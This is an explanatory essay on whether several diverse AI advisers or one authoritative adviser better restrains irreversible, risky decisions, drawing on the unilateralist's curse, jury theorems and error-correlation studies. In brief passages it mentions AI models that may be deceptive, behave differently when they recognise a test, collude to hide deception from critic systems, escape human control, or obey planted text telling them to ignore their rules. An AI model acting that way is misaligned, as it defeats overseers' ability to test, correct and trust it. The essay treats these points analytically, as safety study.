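# Diverse AI Advisers or One Authoritative Adviser: Which Better Restrains Risky Action?

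## Why scattered judgments lead to rash action

Governments, companies and private citizens now ask AI systems for advice on decisions large and small, including some that are irreversible. When several actors can each take an irreversible step on their own, it matters both how good the advice is and whether they all get the same advice. Actors who consult different AI systems may judge the danger differently, and the most optimistic one can act without the others. Actors who all rely on one system will agree with each other, but they will also share its mistakes. Few authors have asked directly which arrangement would better restrain risky action, though older work on group decisions and recent measurements of how AI systems err are both relevant.

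Suppose that five laboratories could each let an AI system redesign itself without human oversight, an irreversible step. All five directors want the best for everybody, and each asks an AI adviser how dangerous the step is. Four advisers judge the danger too great, but the fifth judges it acceptable. The fifth laboratory therefore goes ahead, and the other four cannot prevent this by holding back.

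*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes a consultation much like this one. The head of a leading AI company asks an AI whether to pause. The company's safety team cannot rule out that its latest model is systematically deceptive, and two rivals are reportedly pressing on. In the note's test of this case, the versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available in April 2026 mostly produced detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the head was making the decision. Stronger models have since been released. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin imagined a company head asking the company's own AI whether to launch a product early. If five laboratories each do that, they will have five advisers without anyone having planned it. Those advisers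 may still resemble each other. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) predicts that AIs will advise political leaders and chief executives on most important decisions, and notes that the leading companies' approaches may be correlated because they copy what seems to work.

The problem is clearest in the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity holds off irreversible choices while it works out what it values. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested first cutting the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spending perhaps ten thousand years, or even a million, on the question. Toby Ord, another philosopher, guessed at centuries or more. In Ord's version, ordinary life and most progress would continue, and only bold steps that might lock in the long-term future would have to wait. MichaelA (2020) collected these statements in *Quotes about the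 long reflection*. A few months later, a reader asked how anyone could stop people from taking such steps unilaterally without a totalitarian world government, and MichaelA replied that nobody had a detailed answer. The wait lasts only if everyone who could act holds back, so a single defector would end it for everyone by launching self-replicating probes towards other galaxies.

### The unilateralist's curse

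In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the unilateralist's curse and gave a simple model of it. The curse is that groups tend to take harmful steps too often when any one of several well-meaning members can act alone. The paper is about decision-makers in general and does not discuss AI advisers.

In the model, N actors consider the same step, which has a true value for the common good. A positive value means that the step would do good on balance, a negative one that it would do harm. Nobody knows the true value. Each actor forms an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Let p be the chance that one actor mistakes a particular harmful step for a good one. The chance that one actor refrains is then 1 − p, and the chance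 that all N refrain is that number multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance P that somebody acts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating it are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the step worthwhile only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is roughly 50% with four actors, about 58% with five (1 − 0.84^5), and 97% with twenty.

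The spread of the errors affects the outcome here as much as the number of actors does. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the same five actors take the harmful step only 11% of the time. If it rises to 2, they take it 84% of the time, even though no one has become more reckless on average.

The curse can therefore arise even when no individual is biased. Errors in the model are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimistic ones have no effect, because an actor who overrates the danger holds back like the others. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a group whose members are right more often than not, and who err independently, tends to get closer to the truth as it grows. The theorem concerns something like the group's average, while the curse concerns its highest estimate, which drifts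 further above the truth as the group grows. With five actors and the error spread used above, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, so a step worth −1 looks slightly worth taking to the most optimistic of the five.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't require selfishness, unlike the race between AI companies as people usually describe it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes that race as a situation in which each party gains by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Better advice about risk may not get companies out of it, because a company can understand the danger and still fear that a rival will go first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to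 impose restraint on the whole field. That is a remedy for rivalry, but the curse would remain even among laboratories with no rivalry, so long as they judged the risk differently and each could act alone.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia as a historical example of the unilateralist's curse. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, judged that a few could do little harm and released them, and they later overran large stretches of farmland. The curse is milder when people can reverse a step, but they still waste effort undoing mistakes and may notice the damage late.

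In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but doubted that it applies widely, because societies have built institutions that catch many errors of this kind. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find those side effects. Armstrong thought the curse matters where such safeguards are missing, as with small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. In Armstrong's view, future AI fits all three categories. The point about extreme harms is the most relevant to AI advice. Such events are rare, so there is little data, estimates depend heavily on which model the estimator favours, and different actors reach very different conclusions. Judgments are therefore likely to vary most about the risks where a mistake would do the most harm.

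The risk of rash action grows over time, as the long reflection shows. If twenty actors each reconsider an irreversible step once a decade, they make 2,000 judgments over a thousand years. If each judgment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a wrong decision to go ahead, and the judgments are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 86%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor who cares about the common good and could take or spoil a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. Actors could do this by voting, by demanding a higher estimated benefit before they act, or by letting one party decide for all. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that lone action has often turned out well.

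### When any one actor can block

The same errors can block a good step when everyone must agree to it. If all signatories must ratify a treaty, or if any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate of its value. If the step has a true value of +1 and the errors are the same as before, five well-meaning members with a veto each will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. They acknowledge that some real vetoes reflect national interest, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

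Scattered judgments can prevent an agreement to hold off a dangerous step, or end one already in force. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how binding agreements arise and dissolve, points out that an agreement needs every party's signature to begin, but almost any party can usually leave by itself, as the Paris Agreement on climate change allows. One government that underrates the benefits of a pause can therefore keep it from starting, and one that later comes to underrate the danger can end it. Only an outside enforcer, such as a supranational court, can solve the problem of parties leaving. The study adds that handing negotiations to software agents does not provide such an enforcer, since an agent may find it even easier to stop carrying out an agreement.

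### Scatter and shared error

The basic model assumes that the actors' errors are independent. That assumption may not hold when the actors take advice from AI, and it helps to distinguish two kinds of error.

Suppose that the true chance of disaster from some step is 10%, and that each of five actors will go ahead if its adviser puts the chance below 5%. If the advisers answer 3, 7, 10, 12 and 18%, their average is exactly right, but the actor who heard 3% goes ahead. The cause is scatter, meaning the differences between several judgments of the same risk. If the advisers instead agree closely, answering 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4%, all five actors go ahead. Averaging these answers would not have stopped any of them, because the average is 3%. These advisers have a shared error of seven percentage points. A shared error is the part of a mistake that all judges make together, and averaging cannot remove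 it.

An adviser's mistake on a real question usually has a part shared with other advisers and a part of its own. Error correlation measures this mixture over many questions. It usually falls between 0 and 1 here, where 0 means two advisers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) model each AI's judgment as a combination of a component common to all the AIs and a component of its own. The correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the common component. They estimated it at about 0.6 for pairs of openly available models from different families, and close to 1 for a single model asked the same thing repeatedly. The tasks were checks of facts, mathematics and code, not forecasts of grave risks.

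Correlated errors can change what a group does even when each member's accuracy stays the same. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of AI agents that must track what their teammates believe, uses two beliefs that are each right 80% of the time. When the two share errors, the probability that exactly one is wrong falls, and the probabilities that both are wrong and that neither is wrong each rise by half that amount. For two advisers of that accuracy, the figures are as follows.

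| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Neither wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Whether correlation reduces the danger depends on how many advisers must approve a harmful step. If one mistaken adviser can trigger it, greater correlation lowers the danger from 36% to 28% and then to 20%. If both must approve it, greater correlation raises the danger from 4% to 12% and then to 20%.

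With the five actors of the earlier model, correlated errors again make a harmful step less likely when any actor can take it alone, but more likely when the group averages its estimates first. When any of them can act alone, the chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead is 58% with independent errors, 38% at a correlation of 0.6, and 16% when all five make identical errors. If the group instead averaged its estimates before anyone acted, the corresponding figures would be about 1%, 11% and 16%.

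Li and Hai prove that where one approval suffices, correlated errors also make a group less likely to approve a good proposal that some members misjudge. In the five-actor model, at least one actor almost always takes a step worth +1 if their errors are independent, but if their errors are identical, they all pass it up 16% of the time.

AI advice can change both how much actors' judgments scatter and how much error they share. More accurate advisers would reduce both. But the choice of adviser can also add scatter. In a comparison of models that INSEAD Knowledge describes, the one from the French developer Mistral never recommended formally escalating a concern, even where patients or aircraft might be at risk, while China's DeepSeek answered more like a compliance officer. Two executives with the same facts could reach different decisions because they subscribed to different products. A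 rule requiring different models, training data and developers would aim to limit shared error but would leave actors with scattered answers. A single authoritative adviser, whose judgment everyone must or is expected to follow, would remove the scatter but pass its errors on to every actor. Which approach does less harm when one mistaken actor is enough to cause it?

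## The case for deliberately diverse advisers

Laboratories that all rely on one system cannot easily notice its mistakes, because asking it again will probably produce much the same answer. A system with different flaws might answer differently. The case for requiring diversity is that somebody would then hear that different answer before anyone acts.

The closest proposals to such a rule come from finance, where regulators fear that many firms will buy or sell at once because their AI systems reason alike. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests that a regulator could require the most important institutions to vary their training data, model designs or retraining schedules. Institutions could also report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their usual measures of risk. The study does not discuss irreversible steps, but a rule for AI advisers could work similarly.

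### What a diversity rule would require

A rule about models would stop the actors from all relying on the same underlying system. Inspectors would have to check which model each adviser runs on, because several companies can sell advisers under different brands that use the same one. The rule is meant to keep a flaw peculiar to one model, such as a gap in its reasoning or a weakness to a certain kind of misleading prompt, from affecting every actor.

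Different models can still learn the same mistake from the same material. If most published writing on a technology understates its dangers, two separately designed models trained on it may understate them too. A rule about training data would therefore require developers to use substantially different sources. It would also have to cover what advisers look up when they answer. A workshop report from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, warns that correlated failures become more likely when language models train on similar datasets or take in similar data once they are in use.

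Developers also decide which answers to reward during training and how cautious a model should be. Those choices can affect every model a company makes, even if the designs differ widely. Requiring advisers from different developers can remove errors that come from one company's methods or from its interest in the answer. For example, a laboratory that asks its own AI whether to launch its own product has good reason to consult another developer's AI too.

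Meeting only one of these requirements may achieve little. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that systems built on different models can still form a monoculture, a group so alike that its members fail together. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Without a rule, advisers may not be diverse enough. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that for many tasks, many equally accurate models give conflicting answers in individual cases, so diversity need not reduce accuracy. But ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless someone aims for it. In the market that *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* models, competing firms invest too much in AI and too little in being different.

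The blockchain Ethereum offers a small precedent for deliberate diversity. Many separate computers run the network, and a fault in a program that most of them used could threaten all of it. In a post that Coinlive reproduced, co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that the share of the leading program, Prysm, had fallen from over 70% to under 45%. He credited coordinated action and denied that the market had done it automatically. People can check a limit on any one AI system's share by counting, whereas measuring how strongly two systems' errors correlate may require access to company secrets.

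A badly drafted rule could backfire. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, that very prescriptive requirements could narrow the range of permitted designs and so make firms' systems more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), another model of financial markets, traces correlation to shared training data and common vendors. In that model, a cap on correlation also changes how many firms adopt AI, so a regulator cannot change one without affecting the other.

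### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for consulting several judges is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It has two conditions, competence and independence. Competence means that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the simplest version all are equally likely to be right. Independence means that whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

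Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time about whether a step is too dangerous. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of eleven 92%. If all eleven make the same mistakes, they are right 70% of the time, as one adviser would be. Competence matters as much as independence. If eleven independent advisers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time, so adding advisers makes the decision less reliable.

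Advisers can lack independence even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that push even secret votes in the same direction, such as shared evidence and shared concepts or methods. For AI advisers, shared training data is much like shared evidence, and a common design or training method is much like shared concepts or methods.

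A later version of the theorem allows for such causes, but it puts a limit on the group's accuracy. If the shared evidence points the wrong way on one question in five and the right way on the rest, a very large group's accuracy will approach 80% but never exceed it. Adding advisers who learned from the same evidence cannot raise that limit, but adding some who learned from other evidence might. This is probably the best theoretical reason to require diversity in training data as well as in models.

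The encyclopedia also distinguishes diversity from differences in skill. A rule should seek advisers who are right equally often but for different reasons. Adding much weaker advisers for variety can lower the majority's accuracy.

### What averaging removes

Advisers on risk often give a probability instead of a vote. For numerical estimates there is an exact identity, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits to the machine-learning researchers Krogh and Vedelsby:

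(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the individual advisers, and the second is the variance of their estimates. The identity holds because each adviser's error equals the difference between its estimate and the average plus the difference between the average and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross-terms cancel because the advisers' differences from the average add up to zero.

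Suppose three advisers put the chance of disaster at 2%, 6% and 16%, and the true chance is 10%. Their errors are 8, 4 and 6 percentage points, so their mean squared error is 38.7. Their estimates average 8%, with a variance of 34.7. The squared error of the average is 38.7 − 34.7 = 4, so the average misses by two percentage points, less than any of the three advisers.

If the advisers give the same three answers but the truth is 20%, the variance is still 34.7, because it depends only on the answers. The mean squared error rises to 178.7, and the squared error of the average is 144, because the average is twelve points too low. All three advisers have underestimated the danger, and averaging does not remove that shared error. A regulator who checked only how much the advisers disagreed would rate this panel the same as the earlier one, so spread alone cannot show that advisers are independent.

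More disagreement is not always an improvement. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that increasing diversity can also increase the members' average error. For example, an adviser that answered at random would add a lot of variance but no knowledge. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity from squared error to many other measures of error, so the same trade-off arises for those too.

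Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, such as whether Discord would announce a plan to sell shares to the public. They scored every permitted way of averaging five forecasts drawn from five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model that they had trained to forecast. The best panel took two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok ranked only third on its own, yet leaving it out lowered the panel's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could largely replace the other.

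The gains were small, and Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best panel and to score it. Stronger models have since appeared. Still, the experiment supports the idea that the most useful addition to a panel may be a slightly less accurate adviser that makes different mistakes.

### Disagreement as a warning

The averaging identity also explains why disagreement is informative before anyone knows the truth. The squared error of the advisers' average cannot be negative, so their mean squared error must be at least as large as their variance. If they answer 2%, 6% and 16%, their root-mean-square error is at least about six percentage points, whatever the real danger is. An actor can see from all three answers that the question is unsettled, but not from the 2% alone. Close agreement is not similarly reassuring, because advisers who agree can still be wrong by any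 amount.

Asking one system repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that repeated asking often fails to catch confident errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that disagreement with other models reliably identifies them. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable a second model rated the words in a first model's answer. They scored each warning signal by how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the second model's signal averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be the more capable of the two. On a trivia test, however,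 the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide.

These were small open models answering questions with known answers, so the figures may not carry over to forecasts of unprecedented disasters. The practice is already spreading to business advice. Thomson Reuters describes a product that consults three models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the user should slow down. If laboratories adopted a similar rule for irreversible steps, wide disagreement would give them all a reason to wait.

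### Faults, owners and rivals

Using one adviser everywhere risks common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Insurance Journal's *Global Financial Watchdogs to Ramp Up Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board has warned of herd-like behaviour if too many institutions use the same AI models. Reliance is already concentrated. In a survey conducted between October 2025 and January 2026 and reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI, as did 76% of financial institutions. Just over half of respondents also used Google's models, so many had a second system available.

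The harm from uniformity depends on the decision. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mainly about hiring, cautions against condemning uniformity through a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can ruin a uniform crop. For example, it questions whether a single hiring algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same people.

Deliberate manipulation is a further reason to avoid a single adviser, and it prompted Buterin's proposal of September 2025. If one known model allocated a cryptocurrency project's money, people would plant text wherever they could telling it to ignore its rules and pay them. Buterin proposed an open market, described by Cointelegraph, in which anyone could contribute a model, anyone could trigger a spot check, and a human jury would evaluate the result. Buterin argued, in remarks quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), that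 this would provide "model diversity in real time" and reward both contributors and outside speculators for catching problems quickly.

Whoever owned or captured a single adviser could influence every actor at once, and an open market would make that harder. However, Buterin's scheme relies on jurors who can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can recognize a payment that should never have gone out, but would find it much harder to judge whether 3% or 12% was the better estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

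The engineer Eric Drexler makes a broader argument for relying on many differing AI systems. He set it out for systems far more capable than people in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025). In his scheme, some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and humans choose. No single system has to be trustworthy, because a deception works only if all the critics go along with it. Such collusion becomes harder as the critics grow more numerous, differ more in training and aims, and have fewer ways to communicate. A sceptic could reply that very capable systems might find ways to cooperate that their designers had not foreseen. Drexler's argument also concerns deliberate deception, but honest critics that share a blind spot would miss the same mistake without colluding.

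A diverse group can keep an unpopular view under consideration until evidence arrives. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. An influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued and turned out to be right. The paper is about scientific discovery, where a bold minority view does little harm if it is wrong. When a step is irreversible, the dissenter who deserves protection may be the one who sees a danger the others miss, but diversity will also produce dissenters who see no danger.

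### If each actor follows a different adviser

The main objection to a diversity rule is that it could worsen the unilateralist's curse, because the more the advisers differ, the more likely it is that at least one will say yes. An actor who wants to proceed can also go adviser shopping, consulting several advisers and acting on the most favourable answer. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* lists fragmentation among the dangers of AI advice, because different models and people have conflicting views and risk tolerances. *Worse Together* (2026) offers a partial parallel. In 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for a shared resource, groups fared worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent coordinated for all, though those agents handled requests rather than judged dangers.

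Defenders of diversity can answer that the actors must share or pool the advice before anyone acts. Condorcet's theorem and the averaging identity both describe what a group gains by combining its judgments, so neither applies when each actor follows a different judgment. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* likewise looks to stronger scientific institutions and structured debate to bring conflicting views together. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines a world where everyone has a trusted, truth-seeking adviser and humanity coordinates around the advice to avoid a runaway acceleration of AI, if that danger is real. Such coordination would need a way to settle what the advisers jointly recommend.

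Sharing the estimates is the weaker remedy. A well-meaning director who was told 2% might hold back after also seeing the 6% and the 16%, but nothing would oblige a confident one to do so. Discussion gives each judge more to go on but tends to make their judgments more alike, so the advisers should answer separately before they see one another's reasoning.

A binding pooled verdict, which combines several advisers' judgments into one by a fixed rule before anyone acts, would close the gap that sharing leaves. But every actor would have to give up the freedom to follow its own adviser, just as it would under a single authoritative adviser.

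## The case for one authoritative adviser

If the laboratories must give up the freedom to follow their own advisers anyway, they could skip the panel and all follow one adviser. That adviser need not be wiser than the people it advises. If all five laboratories follow it, the decision depends on one judgment rather than on the most optimistic of five, and that judgment is no more likely to be too optimistic than any one laboratory's.

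### The tallest decides

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person able to take an action does so if they think it worthwhile, and everyone else refrains whatever they think. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the rule still removes the unilateralist's curse, because the group is no more inclined to act than its tallest member. An authoritative adviser could have the same effect.

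The table applies the five-actor model to a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five actors | 58% | 0.01% |
| One adviser, as accurate as each actor | 16% | 16% |
| One adviser, with errors twice as large | 31% | 31% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |

If all five actors follow one adviser whose judgment is no better than their own, the expected harm from the bad step falls by almost three quarters. Even deciding by a single coin toss would do less expected harm than leaving each of the five free to go ahead.

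However, relying on one adviser means missing more good steps, as the last column shows. Suppose that the values of proposed steps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that good and harmful steps are equally common. The average gain per proposal would then be 0.40 with perfect knowledge, 0.21 with five actors who can each act alone, and 0.28 with one adviser as accurate as each actor. The adviser does better than the five actors until its errors are about 1.6 times as large as an actor's. An even less accurate adviser could still help if the harms were much larger than the benefits. Irreversibility also favours the adviser, since actors can often take a wrongly refused step later but cannot undo a wrongly approved one.

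Actors could also correct for the curse themselves. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that some kinds of agent avoid it. With values and errors distributed as above, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. But each actor would have to know roughly how many others there were and trust them to make the same calculation. In their five-actor comparison, letting the tallest actor decide worked nearly as well and required no calculation.

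They also acknowledge that the rule offers no protection against the tallest member's own biases and errors, and that people are very unlikely to accept it. The first weakness applies fully to an authoritative adviser. If the adviser were persistently biased, or captured by someone with an interest in the answer, everyone would be affected. A majority vote did better in their comparison, partly because members' biases can offset each other. The second weakness may matter less for an adviser than for a rule based on height. Bostrom and colleagues expect people to defer more readily to institutions that already have support, although they warn that these can be biased too.

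An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also warns that conformity can help groups that are already powerful. If each boss in a criminal cartel can wreck it by walking out, the public is better off when the bosses find it hard to agree. A few leading AI companies with a common adviser might likewise coordinate on something that outsiders would oppose. The paper concedes that its principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. It replies that scholars may once have deferred so much to authority that the curse usefully offset their deference. Where people still defer too much, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

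### Testing, responsibility and rivals

If only one adviser's answer counts, an actor who dislikes it cannot shop for another. Governments could also concentrate their testing on that adviser. Expertise in testing AI is scarce, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models, and companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them. Some promising methods, such as checking a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require access that developers rarely give. Governments might get that access more easily for one adviser than for ten.

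More testing would not guarantee a reliable adviser. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. It also describes medical machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A single adviser serving every government would need testing in every language they used to consult it. Otherwise the same system might give users different answers, bringing back the inconsistency of having several advisers.

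A single adviser would also make it clearer who must answer for a mistake. When five laboratories consult five systems, each can blame its supplier, and no supplier is responsible for the combined result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a human example of clear responsibility. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility.

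Rivals may find it easier to strike a bargain if they first accept the same account of the danger. A shared account can narrow what they argue about, though it can't make them comply with what they agree. Climate policy offers some support for this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published its first assessment in 1990. In a passage reproduced in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, even scientists who criticise the IPCC's methods credit that assessment with helping to start negotiations on the United Nations climate convention, and the second assessment with contributing to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

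### How binding the advice would be

An authoritative adviser could have one of three levels of power over the actors. At the weakest level, it publishes a finding that everyone must read. Under a duty to consult, an actor must submit its plan to the adviser and answer any objections, but may then proceed. Under a binding refusal, the actor may not proceed if the adviser says no.

Even a published finding could help considerably if the actors took it seriously. In the five-actor model, if each actor averages its own estimate equally with that of an adviser who is just as accurate and errs independently, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 24%. Part of the gain comes from the extra information and part from the actors' estimates differing less from one another. But a confident actor could still ignore the finding.

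A duty to consult an adviser makes its advice harder to ignore. Bostrom and colleagues describe a partial precedent. In the early 2000s, critics objected that two published studies could help people make biological weapons, and a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice about publishing them. The procedure had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped counter the unilateralist's curse.

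A binding refusal works only if it covers everyone who could act. If four of the five actors obey the adviser and the fifth follows its own judgment, the chance of the harmful step rises from 16% to 29%. National law alone would leave the same gap between countries, since the most optimistic government would be the most likely to allow the step. A voluntary ban can hold for a while. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the suspension held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists agreed on guidelines. But the suspension lasted less than a year and involved researchers who largely knew one another, so it is weak evidence that rival states would hold back for decades.

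None of these powers requires the actors to change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". A laboratory director could obey a refusal and still publish an argument against it, which might later persuade the adviser.

### Agreement from evidence and agreement from pressure

People can reach the same conclusion because they have examined the same evidence, or because those who disagree have stopped objecting. Visible disagreement disappears in both cases, but only the shared evidence gives any reason to think the conclusion is right. Silencing dissenters also discards information that might have revealed a shared error.

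It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a consensus reflects knowledge. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* reports three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed for treating it as a sign of knowledge: the experts apply common standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds. The paper also cites an experiment in which similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence. Complete agreement on a hard question may therefore be a reason to ask what happened to any dissenting views.

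The three official bodies that most resemble an authoritative adviser on risk handle disagreement in different ways. All three consist of people, and they describe evidence in their reports but do not rule on whether a particular actor may take a particular step.

In the IPCC, scientists and government representatives agree on the summary for policymakers line by line. The rules allow members to file a formal minority report, but Hulme notes that they rarely do. Guidance issued before the sixth assessment asked authors to seek the "full range of views" without explaining exactly what that meant or how to do it. Observers still disagree about whether the result captures the controversy or only what nearly everyone can accept.

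The *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers more freedom. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot veto the text. The January 2025 edition reported a range of expert opinion on whether AI systems might escape human control. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because the harm would be so great.

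The second edition, published in February 2026, gives four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect modest effects while others expect large falls in wages and employment. They trace much of the disagreement to whether economists assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. That explanation is more useful to an actor than an average of the forecasts, because the actor can see what evidence would settle the disagreement.

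The youngest of the three is the United Nations scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report of July 2026 represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic. It also presents conflicting findings together, such as American data in which employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

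These bodies have the weakest of the three powers. UN News (2026) describes the United Nations panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. They also move slowly. The February 2026 safety report used evidence published before December 2025, and the United Nations (2026) plans its panel's first comprehensive report for 2027. Yet the panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. An AI adviser could reassess a danger the day new evidence appears, which is one reason to prefer it to an annual report.

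The panel also lacks full support from the main rivals. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour. The United States, which has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, voted against, although two Americans serve on the panel. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses, so rival armed forces would need another common adviser.

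### Whether consensus hides the extremes

A body that must issue a single agreed view may leave out the possibilities its members can't agree on. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) made this criticism of the IPCC and argued that it should now explore uncertainty more fully. The paper's main example was the IPCC's fourth assessment, published that year, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100.

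That range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would begin to slide into the sea faster. This process had already affected sea levels, but models could not yet represent it well. The West Antarctic sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, though over a much longer period. The summary acknowledged that ice might contribute more, but its upper figure was lower than in the previous assessment. In excerpts published by Grist, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers focus on such figures while the caveats stay in the long chapters. They saw a parallel in research on the ozone layer, where most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and left them out of nearly all their models until the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led scientists to recognise their importance.

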